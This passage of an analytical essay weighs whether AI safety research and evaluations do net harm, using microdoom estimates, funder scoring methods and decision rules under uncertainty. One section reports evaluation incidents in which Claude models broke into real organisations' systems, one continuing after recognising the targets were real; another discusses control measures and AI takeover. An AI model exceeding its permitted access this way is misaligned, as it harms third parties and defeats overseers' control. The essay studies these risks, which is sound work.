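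Too much conformity also does harm. If 350 people must all approve a beneficial paper, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly objecting, the paper has a 97% chance of being blocked. If only two people must approve it, the chance is about 2%. According to *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical reply, even Bostrom and colleagues concede in the 2016 version of their paper that history does not clearly support the principle of conformity. Some valuable discoveries and disclosures came from people who ignored the consensus. This is a good argument against giving everyone a veto over research, but a weaker one against asking one knowledgeable person before releasing something that nobody can take back.

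### When a safety test does the damage

Tests of dangerous capabilities can also cause harm directly. Evaluators test whether a model could break into computer systems by asking it to attack imitation targets in a sealed environment. If the environment isn't sealed properly, the model may attack real systems.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 of its own test runs, which it began after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. In six runs, about one in 23,500, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real systems. These runs affected three organisations, and neither of the two that Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed.

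Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation company had left them with access. Three models responded differently to signs that the targets were real. The oldest recognised that they were real and continued, another convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

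In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. But in a later assessment, it could not find a single root cause and acknowledged that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added a test with a deliberately misconfigured environment.

The stolen credentials and exposed data did real harm to the three organisations. Someone weighing the overall value of safety testing should count that harm separately from existential risk, because it left the chance of human extinction practically unchanged. The figure for existential risk should include the chance that a future test leads to a catastrophe. Evaluators work with the most capable models, often before release and without the usual safeguards. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in these incidents.

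Suppose developers run a million such tests on models that could cause a catastrophe, and the models reach real systems as often as in Anthropic's review, or about 43 times. If one in 100,000 of these incidents ended in an existential catastrophe, the tests would add about 430 microdooms. But developers also use their models for internal work and sell access to them, so perhaps nine-tenths of this risk would exist without the tests, which would then add only 43. If the chance of catastrophe per incident were one in ten million instead, they would add about 0.4. Nobody knows which chance is closer to the truth, and the rate of incidents should fall as developers learn to seal and monitor their tests. Anthropic thinks telling the model which systems were off limits would probably have prevented the incidents in its review.

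Such incidents may even lower existential risk if they make developers more careful. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, links the breaches to a temporary halt in training and stronger security. If each year of delay lowers existential risk by one percentage point, postponing powerful AI by an hour averts 1.1 microdooms. But an evaluator can't claim credit for an accident on that basis, because a deliberate test in a properly sealed environment could have exposed the same weaknesses without breaking into anyone's systems.

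## A net estimate for different kinds of researcher

One equation can hold all the harms priced so far. For one researcher-year, in microdooms,

net figure = b(1 − λ) − v·t − m − d.

Here b is the gross benefit, and λ is the fraction of it that developers cancel by taking more risks. The timeline shift t is in days, v is the value of each day of delay, and m and d are the expected harms from career moves and disclosures. Both harms also depend on v, because a capabilities job or a leaked shortcut adds risk by making powerful AI arrive sooner. Doubling v therefore doubles v·t, m and d.

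The equation leaves out replaceability, which can't change the sign if the replacement would have been equally careful.

### Three researchers

The equation gives quite different results for a theorist who publishes little, an applied alignment researcher at a frontier developer (a company that builds the most advanced systems), and an evaluator who tests such systems from outside. Each cell below lists low, central and high inputs. A dagger marks inputs taken or calculated from a published figure, and the rest are illustrative.

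| Input, per researcher-year | Theorist | Applied researcher | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross benefit, microdooms | 0.13† / 0.6 / 1.2† | 0 / 2.4 / 10.8† | 0.13† / 1.2† / 2.4 |
| Offset λ | 0 / 0.1 / 0.3 | 0 / 0.3 / 0.9 | 0 / 0.2 / 1.3 |
| Timeline shift | 0 / 2 / 10 minutes | 5 minutes / 53 minutes / 18 hours† | 0 / 2 / 30 minutes |
| Chance of a later move to capabilities | 0 / 1.4%† / 4.1%† | 1.4%† / 4.1%† / 11%† | 1.4%† / 4.1%† / 11%† |
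| Chance of revealing a shortcut | 0 / 0.01% / 0.2% | 0 / 0.01% / 0.2% | 0 / 0.01% / 0.2% |
| Value of delay, microdooms per day | 3.5† / 27 / 137 | 3.5† / 27 / 137 | 3.5† / 27 / 137 |

The 1.2 microdooms are the 2026 calculator's figure for an average researcher-year at a 25% probability of catastrophe, before its discount for replaceability. Multiplying 1.2 by the ratio of median to mean in Jurkovic's Pareto model gives 0.13 for the median researcher, and multiplying it by nine, the ratio for the top tenth, gives 10.8. The 18 hours come from Christiano's guess of "a few days" in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, read as three days and spread over his four years. The applied researcher's central shift of 53 minutes is a tenth of what each capabilities researcher would contribute if 1,000 people at the leading companies did most of the work.

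The *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* gives the two lower percentages for career moves, and the 11% comes from the MATS insider's count. All three are raw rates, and nobody has measured how much entering safety contributes to them. The calculation assumes ten years of safety work and, for those who move, ten years of capabilities work. A year of capabilities work brings powerful AI forward by nearly nine hours for the applied researcher, who would probably move within a leading company, and by 53 minutes for the others. A shortcut saves developers 30 days, half of which they would have saved anyway.

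With central inputs, the applied researcher's net figure is

2.4 × 0.7 − 1.00 − 0.41 − 0.04 = 0.23 microdooms.

The next table changes one input at a time from low to high and keeps the others at their central values.

| Input changed | Theorist | Applied researcher | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all central) | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.84 |
| Gross benefit | 0.02 to 0.99 | −1.5 to 6.1 | −0.02 to 1.8 |
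| Offset λ | 0.51 to 0.33 | 0.95 to −1.2 | 1.1 to −0.48 |
| Timeline shift | 0.48 to 0.29 | 1.1 to −19 | 0.88 to 0.31 |
| Career move | 0.46 to 0.42 | 0.50 to −0.46 | 0.87 to 0.77 |
| Disclosure | 0.49 to −0.33 | 0.27 to −0.55 | 0.88 to 0.06 |
| Value of delay | 0.53 to 0.07 | 1.5 to −5.6 | 0.94 to 0.36 |

Changing one input at a time understates the uncertainty. If every input moves in the harmful direction at once, all three researchers do net harm, and if every input moves the other way, all three do good.

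The theorist's net estimate stays positive as long as the chance of revealing a shortcut is below about 0.12% a year, or one in 840. I doubt that anyone can estimate such a small chance to within a factor of ten. Publishing little presumably lowers the chance of disclosure, but it also lowers the benefit if nobody can use the results. At the low gross benefit of 0.13 microdooms, the harm roughly cancels the benefit.

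**The applied researcher.** Every input can make this figure negative, so the central estimate of 0.23 is hardly evidence that the work helps. The timeline shift has by far the largest effect, and the figure turns negative once the shift exceeds about 65 minutes a year. A researcher with the highest shift would probably also have a high gross benefit, but even a gross benefit of 10.8 microdooms would leave a net figure of −13. With the calculator's low value of delay, the same researcher's net figure would be about 5.

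Two arguments against safety work at frontier developers each rule out most of its benefit but imply very different amounts of harm. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* claims that general safety methods can't catch up with the complexity that other engineers keep adding. On that view, the gross benefit is close to zero, but the work still helps developers turn models into products and can inspire new capabilities. With the other inputs at their central values, the net estimate is −1.5.

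*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* argues, by contrast, that companies fund safety work until another dollar spent on it is worth no more to them commercially than another dollar spent on capabilities, so they would have paid for commercially useful safety work anyway. If so, most of the spillover would have happened anyway too. A small harm remains, because a talented researcher who accepts less pay than an equally good replacement would demand leaves the company more money for capabilities. If the savings pay for a hundredth of a capabilities researcher at the same company, this adds 0.1 microdooms a year. According to the post, this harm isn't very important because safety budgets are small. The post also argues that people who care about existential risk probably do the job better than commercial incentives require, and that this is a good reason to have them there.

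Outside researchers who do commercially useful safety work may do slightly more harm than company employees, because every developer can use their published results for free.

**The evaluator.** Here λ decides the sign. The offset covers only cases in which a good test result encourages a developer to go further than it should, since the gross benefit already includes the response to any dangers the evaluator finds. The figure turns negative at λ = 0.9. (Test accidents matter less. Spread over 500 evaluator-years, the 43 microdooms from a million imperfectly sealed tests come to 0.09 each.)

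*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* gives a reason why λ might exceed 1. It argues that without government enforcement, only cautious developers act on safety findings, so they slow down while reckless competitors attract the investment and take the lead. The argument is strongest when a finding calls for months of extra testing, and much weaker when it leads to a quick fix that barely delays a cautious developer. It also applies less to an evaluator whose results feed into binding rules, because reckless developers are subject to those rules too.

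### When the most influential people are also the riskiest

To include harm in Jurkovic's Pareto model, one can keep the sizes of the effects and change some of the signs. The most influential tenth of researchers contribute 257 of the mean 286 microdooms, and everyone else contributes the other 29. If 30% of the influential group's effect is harmful, and 10% of everyone else's, the mean becomes

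257 × (0.7 − 0.3) + 29 × (0.9 − 0.1) ≈ 126 microdooms.

The mean falls by 56%, and the field's total falls from 10 percentage points to 4.4. But the median researcher's estimate falls only from 31 microdooms to an expected 25, because that researcher has the lower chance of doing harm. Most people in the field could correctly conclude that the possibility of harm makes little difference to their own figure, even though it removes more than half of the field's benefit. If more than about 54% of the influential group's effect were harmful, the whole field would do net harm.

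The 30% is illustrative, but there are reasons to expect a higher rate among influential researchers. To have a large effect, technical work usually has to reach the people who build advanced systems. They adopt it most readily when it improves their products, which is also how it speeds up AI, as happened with RLHF. A paper on RLHF that nobody read would have done little good or harm. Influential researchers are also more attractive to investors and to companies hiring for capabilities work, and more people copy their work if they publish something hazardous.

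But someone who persuades governments to require independent testing may have a large effect without improving any product. Influential people may also be more careful, or have colleagues who catch their mistakes. The correlation between influence and harm is plausible, particularly for applied work, but nobody has measured it.

The total may depend on very few people. Extending the model's published percentiles to all 350 researchers suggests that the most influential one accounts for roughly a third of the field's effect. If that person's work is harmful, the expected total for the field is about zero, even though the other 349 help on balance. A review of 50 researchers chosen at random would miss this person six times out of seven.

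Headcounts have the same weakness. MATS reports that it has trained 446 fellows, that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security, and that around 10% have co-founded AI safety startups. The founders may well account for much more than a tenth of the programme's effect, for better or worse. The share of alumni working in safety is therefore useful for estimating the typical outcome, but not very useful for estimating the programme's total effect.

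### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Independent mistakes partly cancel across a field and shared ones don't, but real uncertainty is probably a mixture, which a two-state example can represent.

Suppose each researcher either raises or lowers the risk by 10 microdooms, with an 80% chance of lowering it. In one version, whether one researcher helps is independent of whether the others do. In the other, each researcher's chance of helping depends on whether the field's shared assumptions are right. There is an 80% chance that they are right, in which case each researcher has a 90% chance of helping. If they are wrong, each has only a 40% chance. The average chance of helping is still 80%.

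| Number of researchers | Chance of net harm, independent signs | Chance of net harm, two states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 15% |
| 101 | Practically 0 | 20% |
| 1,001 | Practically 0 | 20% |

With 1,001 researchers, the expected reduction is about 6,000 microdooms in both versions. When the signs are independent, the actual reduction is nearly always between 5,500 and 6,500. In the two-state version, the field lowers the risk by about 8,000 microdooms if the assumptions are right and raises it by about 2,000 if they are wrong, and hiring more researchers doesn't change the 20% chance that they are wrong.

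A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce risks to humanity's long-term future, similarly pictures each grant or project as a coin slightly biased towards doing good. The overall result depends on how many coins there are, whether one dominates the total, and how strongly they are correlated. The manager's gut feeling is that there are a fair number of coins, that one or a few are reasonably likely to dominate, and that the correlation is high but well short of perfect.

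The same manager doubts that any action meant to improve the long-term future has much more than a 60 or 70% chance of doing so, but warns readers not to rely on those numbers. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (2026) puts the chance that AI safety has been net positive so far at perhaps 60%, and adds that new arguments could easily change this estimate. The estimate covers the whole field, and a new researcher's work may be nothing like the field's past work, so it can't simply be used as the chance that the researcher's work will be net positive.

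The most important shared uncertainty is probably whether faster AI progress is bad at all. Christiano thinks it's plausible that it was good for people to realize earlier what AI could do. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a year of delay lowers the risk by one percentage point and a 20% chance that it raises the risk by half a point. The applied researcher's central figure is 0.23 microdooms in the first case and 2.4 in the second, which averages to 0.66. One person can use that average, but if faster progress is bad, everyone's timeline shift adds risk, and a thousand people who each thought their own contribution acceptable will all have made the same mistake.

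Another shared uncertainty is how people respond to warning signs. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* compares safety effort to a thermostat. Visible failures worry companies and governments, so they put more effort into safety. The failures then become rarer, worry fades, and effort falls. If this is right, work that prevents visible failures mostly replaces effort that those failures would have prompted. It could even do harm by preventing a frightening but survivable incident that would have led to a treaty.

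The post distinguishes the period before AI systems could take over the world from a later one in which only control measures prevent them from doing so. It argues that it would be better if companies didn't use control measures in the earlier period, because they might keep failures small and out of sight, but that these measures are very important in the later period. It argues that tests for misalignment are mostly good from the later period onwards, since finding problems earlier could also prevent a stronger warning. Ambitious theoretical work that may only be useful later is less likely to suppress warnings, which counts modestly in the theorist's favour.

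The thermostat argument is a doubtful guide to any one decision. According to the post, the response can be late and jerky and can overshoot or undershoot, and it's hard to know when AI systems become able to take over. Someone who holds back control measures to allow a useful scare may get a catastrophe instead. The argument is more persuasive as a reason to lower the estimated benefit of work that prevents only embarrassing failures. All researchers who do such work share this uncertainty, so their mistakes wouldn't cancel out.

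### How funders score possible harm

Funders have to make these judgements for many projects at once, and some use scales that allow negative scores. The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* describes how one manager investigates an application and scores it from −5 to +5, and others may add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average exceeds a threshold. That threshold had varied between 2.0 and 2.5, but was 2.9 when the fund described the process.

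In principle, a score of zero means a grant would do as much good as burning the money, and a negative score means it would do harm in expectation, leaving aside its financial cost. Not all managers follow this rule. One has said they usually give a low positive score to a grant that seems slightly harmful, so that more confident colleagues can outvote them. Another gives a negative score but offers to change it if others feel strongly.

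A single negative score can decide whether a project gets money. If two managers give 5 and 4 and a third gives −1, the average is 2.7 and the fund rejects the grant. If the third manager enters +1 out of politeness, the average is 3.3 and the fund approves it. The +1 also leaves no record that anyone expected harm.

Even an average of honest scores can hide a large risk, because nobody can score below −5. If four managers give 5 and one gives −5, the average is 3.0, enough for approval. This may be reasonable if the fifth manager expects about as much harm as the others expect good, but a manager who expects a hundred times as much harm can still only give −5. The problem matters most for influential projects, whose possible harms may be far larger than an ordinary grant's benefits.

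The AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund partly addresses this with a separate check. Its *Our grantmaking process* describes the same scale, with a threshold likely to be between 2.5 and 3, but the fund also tries to screen out grants with a high enough probability of large harm. It is particularly concerned about work that could greatly speed up AI progress, and also about work that makes safety-washing easy. The fund backs risky projects in the hope of a few big successes, as venture capitalists do, but a bad grant can do harm, while a venture capitalist usually loses at most the investment.

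The Survival and Flourishing Fund has used a method with less room for objections. In a round that distributed $9.6 million, each recommender described the value of a grant with three numbers: how much good the first dollar would do, how many dollars would be useful, and how quickly the value declined in between. Software then went through the recommenders in turn, allocating $1,000 at a time to whatever each valued most. An applicant needed only one enthusiastic recommender to get funded. Another recommender who thought the project harmful could argue against it in a meeting, but couldn't subtract money from it. Recommenders normally considered whether a project might backfire, but the method is still vulnerable to the unilateralist's curse, because the recommender who most overestimates a project can fund it.

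Some evaluation models leave out harm completely. The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) estimates how much research a prize, a social event or a workshop produces, and weights each kind of research by its relevance to safety. Research on adversarial robustness, which makes models harder to fool with malicious inputs, has a weight of 1. Work on trojans (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) has a weight of 10, work on making AI systems averse to power has 100, and research of limited relevance has zero. No weight is negative, so moving a researcher from an irrelevant topic to a relevant one always counts as an improvement, even if work on the relevant topic speeds up AI development.

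The same calculation could easily include negative weights. If 30% of the effect of research weighted at 100 were harmful, its average weight would fall to 40. The Center for AI Safety warns that two plausible sets of relevance weights can lead to results more than a thousandfold apart, but even across that range, the estimate can't show net harm if every weight is zero or higher.

Records of past harm would help set these inputs, but they are poor. The Long-Term Future Fund manager admitted that the fund had not tracked its harmful grants very well. The manager couldn't name the ten worst or estimate their damage, but said the fund was working on this. Tracking would take some effort because the fund makes many grants. According to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, it received 878 applications between March 2022 and March 2023 and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million.

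A funder that wants to find its worst grants would also have to look beyond technical results. The manager believes that the community around the fund very likely caused some of the worst accelerations of AI in the past decade, mostly through conversations and introductions that led to new companies. A follow-up form about grantees' papers would miss these effects. Some also appear only years after the grant, when it is hard to say what would have happened without it.

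## What to do when the sign is unknown

Without good records of past harm, researchers and funders have to rely on judgement. Several people who have thought hard about the question put the odds of doing good only slightly above even.

*A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* opens with Holden Karnofsky's estimate that a person's work on AI has a "50+ε%" chance of doing good, meaning barely above half. Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, and works at Anthropic. He gave the estimate in a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, had asked whether someone with a well-defined project could be 60% confident of helping, or more like 51%. Karnofsky thought the chance was below 51%, because people tend to overestimate how robustly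 good their actions are, and each new consideration moves the odds closer to even.

Karnofsky was judging effects on the whole future, over billions of years. Some of his doubts are about whether humans should stay in control, since AI systems might turn out wiser or kinder than the people who restrain them. Counting microdooms means assuming that averting a catastrophe is good, so it leaves these doubts out. Other doubts do affect the count, such as the possibility that an alignment method might draw people away from a better one or give them a false sense of security. For a narrower goal, Karnofsky agreed that 60% was more reasonable. He also expected better odds from doubling all the work in the field than from one person's project, because independent errors partly cancel.

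The list's own figure, a 60% chance that AI safety has been net positive so far, is compatible with Karnofsky's. If 1,001 researchers have effects of equal size and independent signs, each needs only a 50.4% chance of doing good for the field to have a 60% chance of doing good on balance. If everyone's effect has the same sign, each researcher's chance is 60%. If a career either removes or adds 49 microdooms, the expected net reduction is about 0.4 microdooms in the first case and 10 in the second. Estimates for one researcher can therefore differ 25-fold under the same belief about the field, without accounting for the possibility that newcomers do different work from their predecessors.

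The probability that work helps doesn't measure how large its good and bad effects would be. Work with a 51% chance of helping does harm in expectation if a backfire would be more than about 4% larger than a success. At 60%, the backfire would have to be more than 50% larger.

Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Karnofsky's former organisation, reached a similar view from individual funding decisions. Whenever he investigated an AI-related project for its effect on the long-term future, he concluded that it was nearly as likely to do harm as good. He ended up mostly funding work that creates knowledge and trains people. This mostly postpones the problem, because the trainees will also have to choose projects.

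### Acting on the average

Suppose a researcher can spend the next year on a bold project, a modest one, or neither. The bold project has a 60% chance of averting 10 microdooms and a 40% chance of adding 10. The modest one almost certainly averts 1.

Someone who maximises expected value chooses the bold project, because it averts 2 microdooms on average. If its probability of reducing risk were 51%, it would avert only 0.2 on average, which is worse than the modest project but still better than doing nothing.

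Larger stakes can make up for poor odds. A project that could either avert or add 1,000 microdooms averts 20 on average if its sign probability is 51%. Karnofsky recommends AI safety work on roughly these grounds, describing it as "51/49 on maybe the most important thing that will ever happen to humanity". But if the true sign probability is 49%, the same project adds 20 microdooms on average, and nobody can tell 51% from 49% by thinking about it. Karnofsky still thinks AI is probably the most important problem to work on, but because of this uncertainty he doesn't think it leads by orders of magnitude, and he wouldn't tell someone with an excellent opportunity in global health to drop it for mediocre AI work.

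### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

Many people would refuse a gamble that has a 40% chance of making things worse, even if its average outcome is positive. Clatterbuck (2024), in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, a talk on work at Rethink Priorities, distinguishes three attitudes that could lead people to refuse. Some people care most about avoiding the worst outcomes. Some hate the thought that their own effort will achieve nothing or do harm. Others dislike betting when they don't know the probabilities.

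Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities opens *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* with a choice between a 99% chance of saving 10 people and a 1% chance of saving 1,200. The riskier option saves more people on average, 12 against 9.9. Risk-weighted expected utility, one of the two formal theories Rethink Priorities used, can favour the safer option. It starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by a reduced version of its probability. If the probability is squared, for example, the safer option scores 10 × 0.99² ≈ 9.8 and the riskier one scores 1,200 × 0.01² = 0.12.

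For the bold project, the worst outcome is −10, and there is a 60% chance of doing 20 better than that. Its score is

−10 + 0.6² × 20 = −2.8.

Under this rule, the modest project scores about 1 and is the best choice, while the bold project ranks below doing nothing. Squaring is a fairly strong form of risk aversion, but a milder form is enough to rule out the bold project, which scores below zero at any exponent above 1.36. At a sign probability of 51%, an exponent of 1.03 is enough.

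According to Clatterbuck, speculative projects with a higher chance of backfiring quickly become net negative for people who dislike making no difference or betting on unknown probabilities. If the chance of backfiring is high enough, these projects can also look bad to people who want to avoid the worst outcomes. Some lower-risk projects do very well under these attitudes. A reader found that nearly all the risk-averse weightings in the cross-cause model gave the AI megaproject, where 30% of effects are harmful, a negative value.

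The result depends on what the researcher applies the weighting to. The score of −2.8 comes from applying it to the researcher's own effect. If the researcher instead cares about whether humanity survives, and the chance of that is 80%, the bold project raises it to 80.0002% on average. Squaring both numbers leaves the larger one larger, so even a very risk-averse person would prefer the bold project to doing nothing. When survival and catastrophe are the only outcomes, rejecting the project under this rule therefore reflects the researcher's wish to avoid personally doing harm, not a fear of catastrophe.

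Turning down bold projects because they might do harm can be self-defeating for a group. If 101 researchers each do so and the signs of their projects are independent, they pass up about 200 microdooms of expected benefit and a 98% chance of doing good overall. Their caution is easier to defend if all the projects depend on the same uncertain assumption, because the group would then have the same 40% chance of doing harm as a single project.

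The result also changes if some outcomes are worse than extinction. Clatterbuck mentions a miserable AI dictatorship and the mistreatment of digital minds on a huge scale. A project that makes extinction less likely but such a future more likely could look terrible to someone who wants to avoid the worst outcomes. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2022) discusses the related claim that risk-averse weighting on behalf of future people makes preventing extinction less desirable, because continued survival carries great risks. If this claim is right, it is uncertain whether averting a microdoom does good, as well as whether the project does.

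People who agree on a rule may still disagree about which projects are safe. Clatterbuck rates AI governance and evaluations as low-risk, but warns that this part of the talk is speculative. Karnofsky thinks nearly anything related to policy either centralises or decentralises power. Centralisation makes it easier to prevent misaligned AI but also easier for a small group to seize power, so he puts the chance that such work does harm close to 50%.

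### Shrinking a speculative estimate

Karnofsky's older argument, in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), is about the estimate itself. He compares a new restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with an older one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The older restaurant is the better choice, because three reviews are weak evidence. A beer-rating site he cites corrects for this by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all at the site's average score of 3.66. The same formula would give the new restaurant 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

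The equivalent for an impact estimate is to average it with a prior, which is what someone would have believed about such projects before seeing the estimate. If the prior and the estimate's error both follow normal distributions, each gets a weight equal to one divided by its variance. For a prior with mean m and standard deviation s, and an estimate x whose error has standard deviation e,

adjusted estimate = (m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²).

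Suppose the prior for a year of safety work has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 microdoom. The estimate for the bold project is 2, but the sign probability of 60% could easily be 50% or 70%, so a reasonable standard deviation for the error is also 2. The adjusted estimate is 0.4. If the error in the modest project's estimate of 1 has a standard deviation of only 0.5, its adjusted estimate is 0.8, and the modest project is the better choice. If both estimates were equally unreliable, both would shrink by the same proportion and the bold project would stay ahead.

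The adjustment shrinks the largest estimates most. With the same prior, and an error as large as the estimate x, the formula gives x / (x² + 1). An estimate of 10 microdooms shrinks to 0.1 and an estimate of 100 to 0.01, so a wild guess counts for less the larger it is. This holds only if the error grows with the estimate. With a fixed error, a larger estimate would still give a larger result.

The result depends heavily on the prior. GiveWell recounts that when the beer site appeared to reduce its number of imaginary reviews, lesser-known beers overtook mainstream ones at the top of its list. For safety research, even the right comparison group is unclear. Clatterbuck cites surveys in which researchers typically say that an effective project averts 10 to 1,000 microdooms per billion dollars. If a researcher-year costs $200,000, it averts 0.002 to 0.2 microdooms at those rates. A prior centred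 on zero with a standard deviation of 0.2 reduces the bold project's estimate to 0.02 and the modest one's to 0.14.

A prior centred on zero can't turn a positive estimate negative. In the original example, the adjusted estimate for the bold project falls below zero only if the prior mean is below −0.5. Someone who shares Dickens's view that much past safety research did harm might well choose such a prior, but doing so largely restates the question of whether the field does harm. GiveWell suggests that the method also works with log-normal distributions, which suit impact estimates with a few very large values. But a log-normal quantity is always positive, so that version can't represent a project that backfires.

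GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* expresses the same caution without a formula. It favours more hesitation when the reasoning behind an action is less certain, and objects to treating a shaky probability as equivalent to a well-founded one.

### When the range includes zero

All three approaches so far require a single number for the sign probability. Someone might find any single number arbitrary and be willing to say only that the probability lies between 45% and 75%, a range known as an imprecise probability. The bold project's average effect is then anywhere from adding 1 microdoom to averting 5.

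A rule known as maximality rules out an option only if some other option is better at every probability in the range. The bold project is better than doing nothing at 75% and worse at 45%, so the rule permits both. This differs from a tie, where half a microdoom of extra benefit would decide in favour of the bold project. Here the extra benefit only moves the range of expected net benefit to between −0.5 and 5.5 microdooms, which still includes zero.

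In this example, the modest project is better than doing nothing, because it averts 1 microdoom whatever the bold project's sign. Anthony DiGiovanni, who has written a series of forum essays on the subject, would not accept that the modest project is so predictable. In *Resource guide* (2025), DiGiovanni claims that people who want to benefit everyone impartially, and who take proper account of their limited knowledge, are clueless about their overall impact. The argument starts from unawareness, which means that many possible consequences of an action have never occurred to the person choosing it. In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), DiGiovanni writes that people can't trust their intuitions to allow for these consequences precisely enough. They can think only of broad categories of outcome, each covering many possible worlds, and there are many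 reasonable ways to value each category. DiGiovanni would calculate the expected value under all of them, and argues that the resulting ranges are too wide to rank any strategy above another.

Not knowing whether the unknown consequences are good or bad overall isn't evidence that they cancel out exactly.

A better objection is that maximality can permit a series of choices that is certain to turn out worse than another. Suppose one project averts 15 microdooms if early warnings about AI do good and adds 10 if they do harm, while a second project does the reverse. If the chance that warnings do good is anywhere between 30% and 70%, each project's expected effect ranges from adding 2.5 microdooms to averting 7.5. Maximality therefore permits turning down each project, even though doing both would certainly avert 5 microdooms. A defender can reply that people should judge such projects as a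 package, and one forum commenter who feels clueless about AI is looking for portfolios that hedge against harm. But a hedge works only as far as one project's gains offset the other's losses, and it offers no protection against a consequence that nobody has thought of.

Other critics think people should act as though they had precise probabilities, even when choosing them feels arbitrary. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* suggests less demanding rules than maximality, and points out that doing nothing is also an action, though one with a relatively small direct impact. The bold project is better than doing nothing across five-sixths of the range between 45% and 75%, and a graded rule could take that into account.

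DiGiovanni's conclusion concerns everything that will ever happen, whereas a net figure in microdooms covers only the probability of an existential catastrophe. That makes the figure easier to estimate, but many effects could still be unknown, because it is hard to predict how governments and rival developers will respond to a safety result.

### Is trying better than improvising?

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum finds this kind of doubt too pessimistic, and compares safety research to preparing for an unfamiliar board game. Two equally skilled teams have an hour with the rulebook. One studies it, while the other throws it away and watches television. Neither gets any feedback before the game begins, and the first team's ideas could prove counterproductive, but the commenter would still bet on that team. The commenter argues that a great deal of safety research should likewise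 easily do better than not thinking about the problem in advance, and gives the example of working out what happens if a cosmic ray flips a bit in an AI system's memory.

The other person in the exchange agreed that private thought is mostly harmless but did not think publication was. A published paper reaches people who may have different values or accept different trade-offs. Reducing the risk of extinction could also make futures with enormous suffering more likely. The two eventually found that they really disagreed about how much technical work is harmless on every plausible view. One thought most of it was, and the other thought hardly any was.

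The board-game analogy is a good answer to a general feeling that nobody can know whether they are helping. It is less useful for choosing a project, because the studious team in the game keeps its notes to itself. If the other team could read the notes and use them to start the game early, the bet would look worse. The analysis in the cosmic-ray example avoids this problem because it gives a developer little that would speed up AI, whereas a new training method might give them more.

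The same commenter proposes disregarding an upside only when there is a comparably clear and strong downside. A firefighter, for example, doesn't stop spraying water just because wetting a wall might have unforeseen effects. But people can describe the downside of RLHF as specifically as the upside, so applying this rule still requires the detailed estimate.

### What finding out is worth

Suppose the researcher could learn the bold project's sign before starting, and would switch to the modest project on bad news. Let p be the chance that the bold project helps, b its benefit, h its harm if it backfires, and a the smaller, certain benefit of the modest project. Without the information, the researcher gets the better of p·b − (1 − p)·h and a. With it, they get b with probability p and a otherwise. If the bold project was already the better choice, the gain from finding out is

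p·b + (1 − p)·a − [p·b − (1 − p)·h] = (1 − p)·(a + h).

That is the chance of bad news multiplied by what switching saves. If the modest project was the better choice, the gain is p·(b − a), the chance of good news multiplied by the extra benefit. With 10 microdooms at stake in the bold project and 1 in the modest one, the figures are:

| Chance that the bold project helps | Best average without finding out | Average after finding out | Gain |
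|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 55% | 1 | 5.95 | 4.95 |
| 60% | 2 | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| 75% | 5 | 7.75 | 2.75 |
| 90% | 8 | 9.1 | 1.1 |

At 60%, finding out the sign is worth more than twice as much as the project. The gain is largest at 55%, where the researcher has no reason to prefer either project. Even if the investigation took two-thirds of the year, and the remaining work achieved proportionally less, the researcher would still do slightly better by investigating.

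Real evidence is never this reliable. If an investigation gives the right answer 75% of the time, the average rises from 2 to 3.95 microdooms, a gain of about 2. If it is right only 55% of the time, it is worth nothing, because the bold project would still average about 1.02 after an unfavorable result, slightly above the modest one, and the researcher would choose it whatever the result.

Investigating first also appeals to people who disagree about how to act when the sign is unknown. With perfect information and squared probabilities, it scores 1 + 0.6² × 9 = 4.24, compared with 1 for the modest project. For someone whose probability ranges from 45% to 75%, it beats both projects throughout that range, so it is the right choice even under maximality. In the shrinkage formula, better evidence reduces the error, so a good estimate keeps more of its value.

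If many people's work depends on the same uncertain assumption, one investigation can inform all of them. If 100 researchers are considering bold projects whose effects share the same unknown sign, learning that sign is worth 440 microdooms. That is a strong reason to pay someone to trace whether developers used past safety results, and what they would have used instead.

Investigators can't observe existential risk directly, so they have to rely on intermediate evidence. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer thread from July 2026, a reader asked DiGiovanni whether cluelessness about topics such as building the AI safety movement came from a lack of theory, the impossibility of testing a theory, or considerations that no theory could account for. DiGiovanni thought it was mostly a lack of theory, which leaves some hope of reducing the cluelessness.

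### Starting a career and stopping a programme

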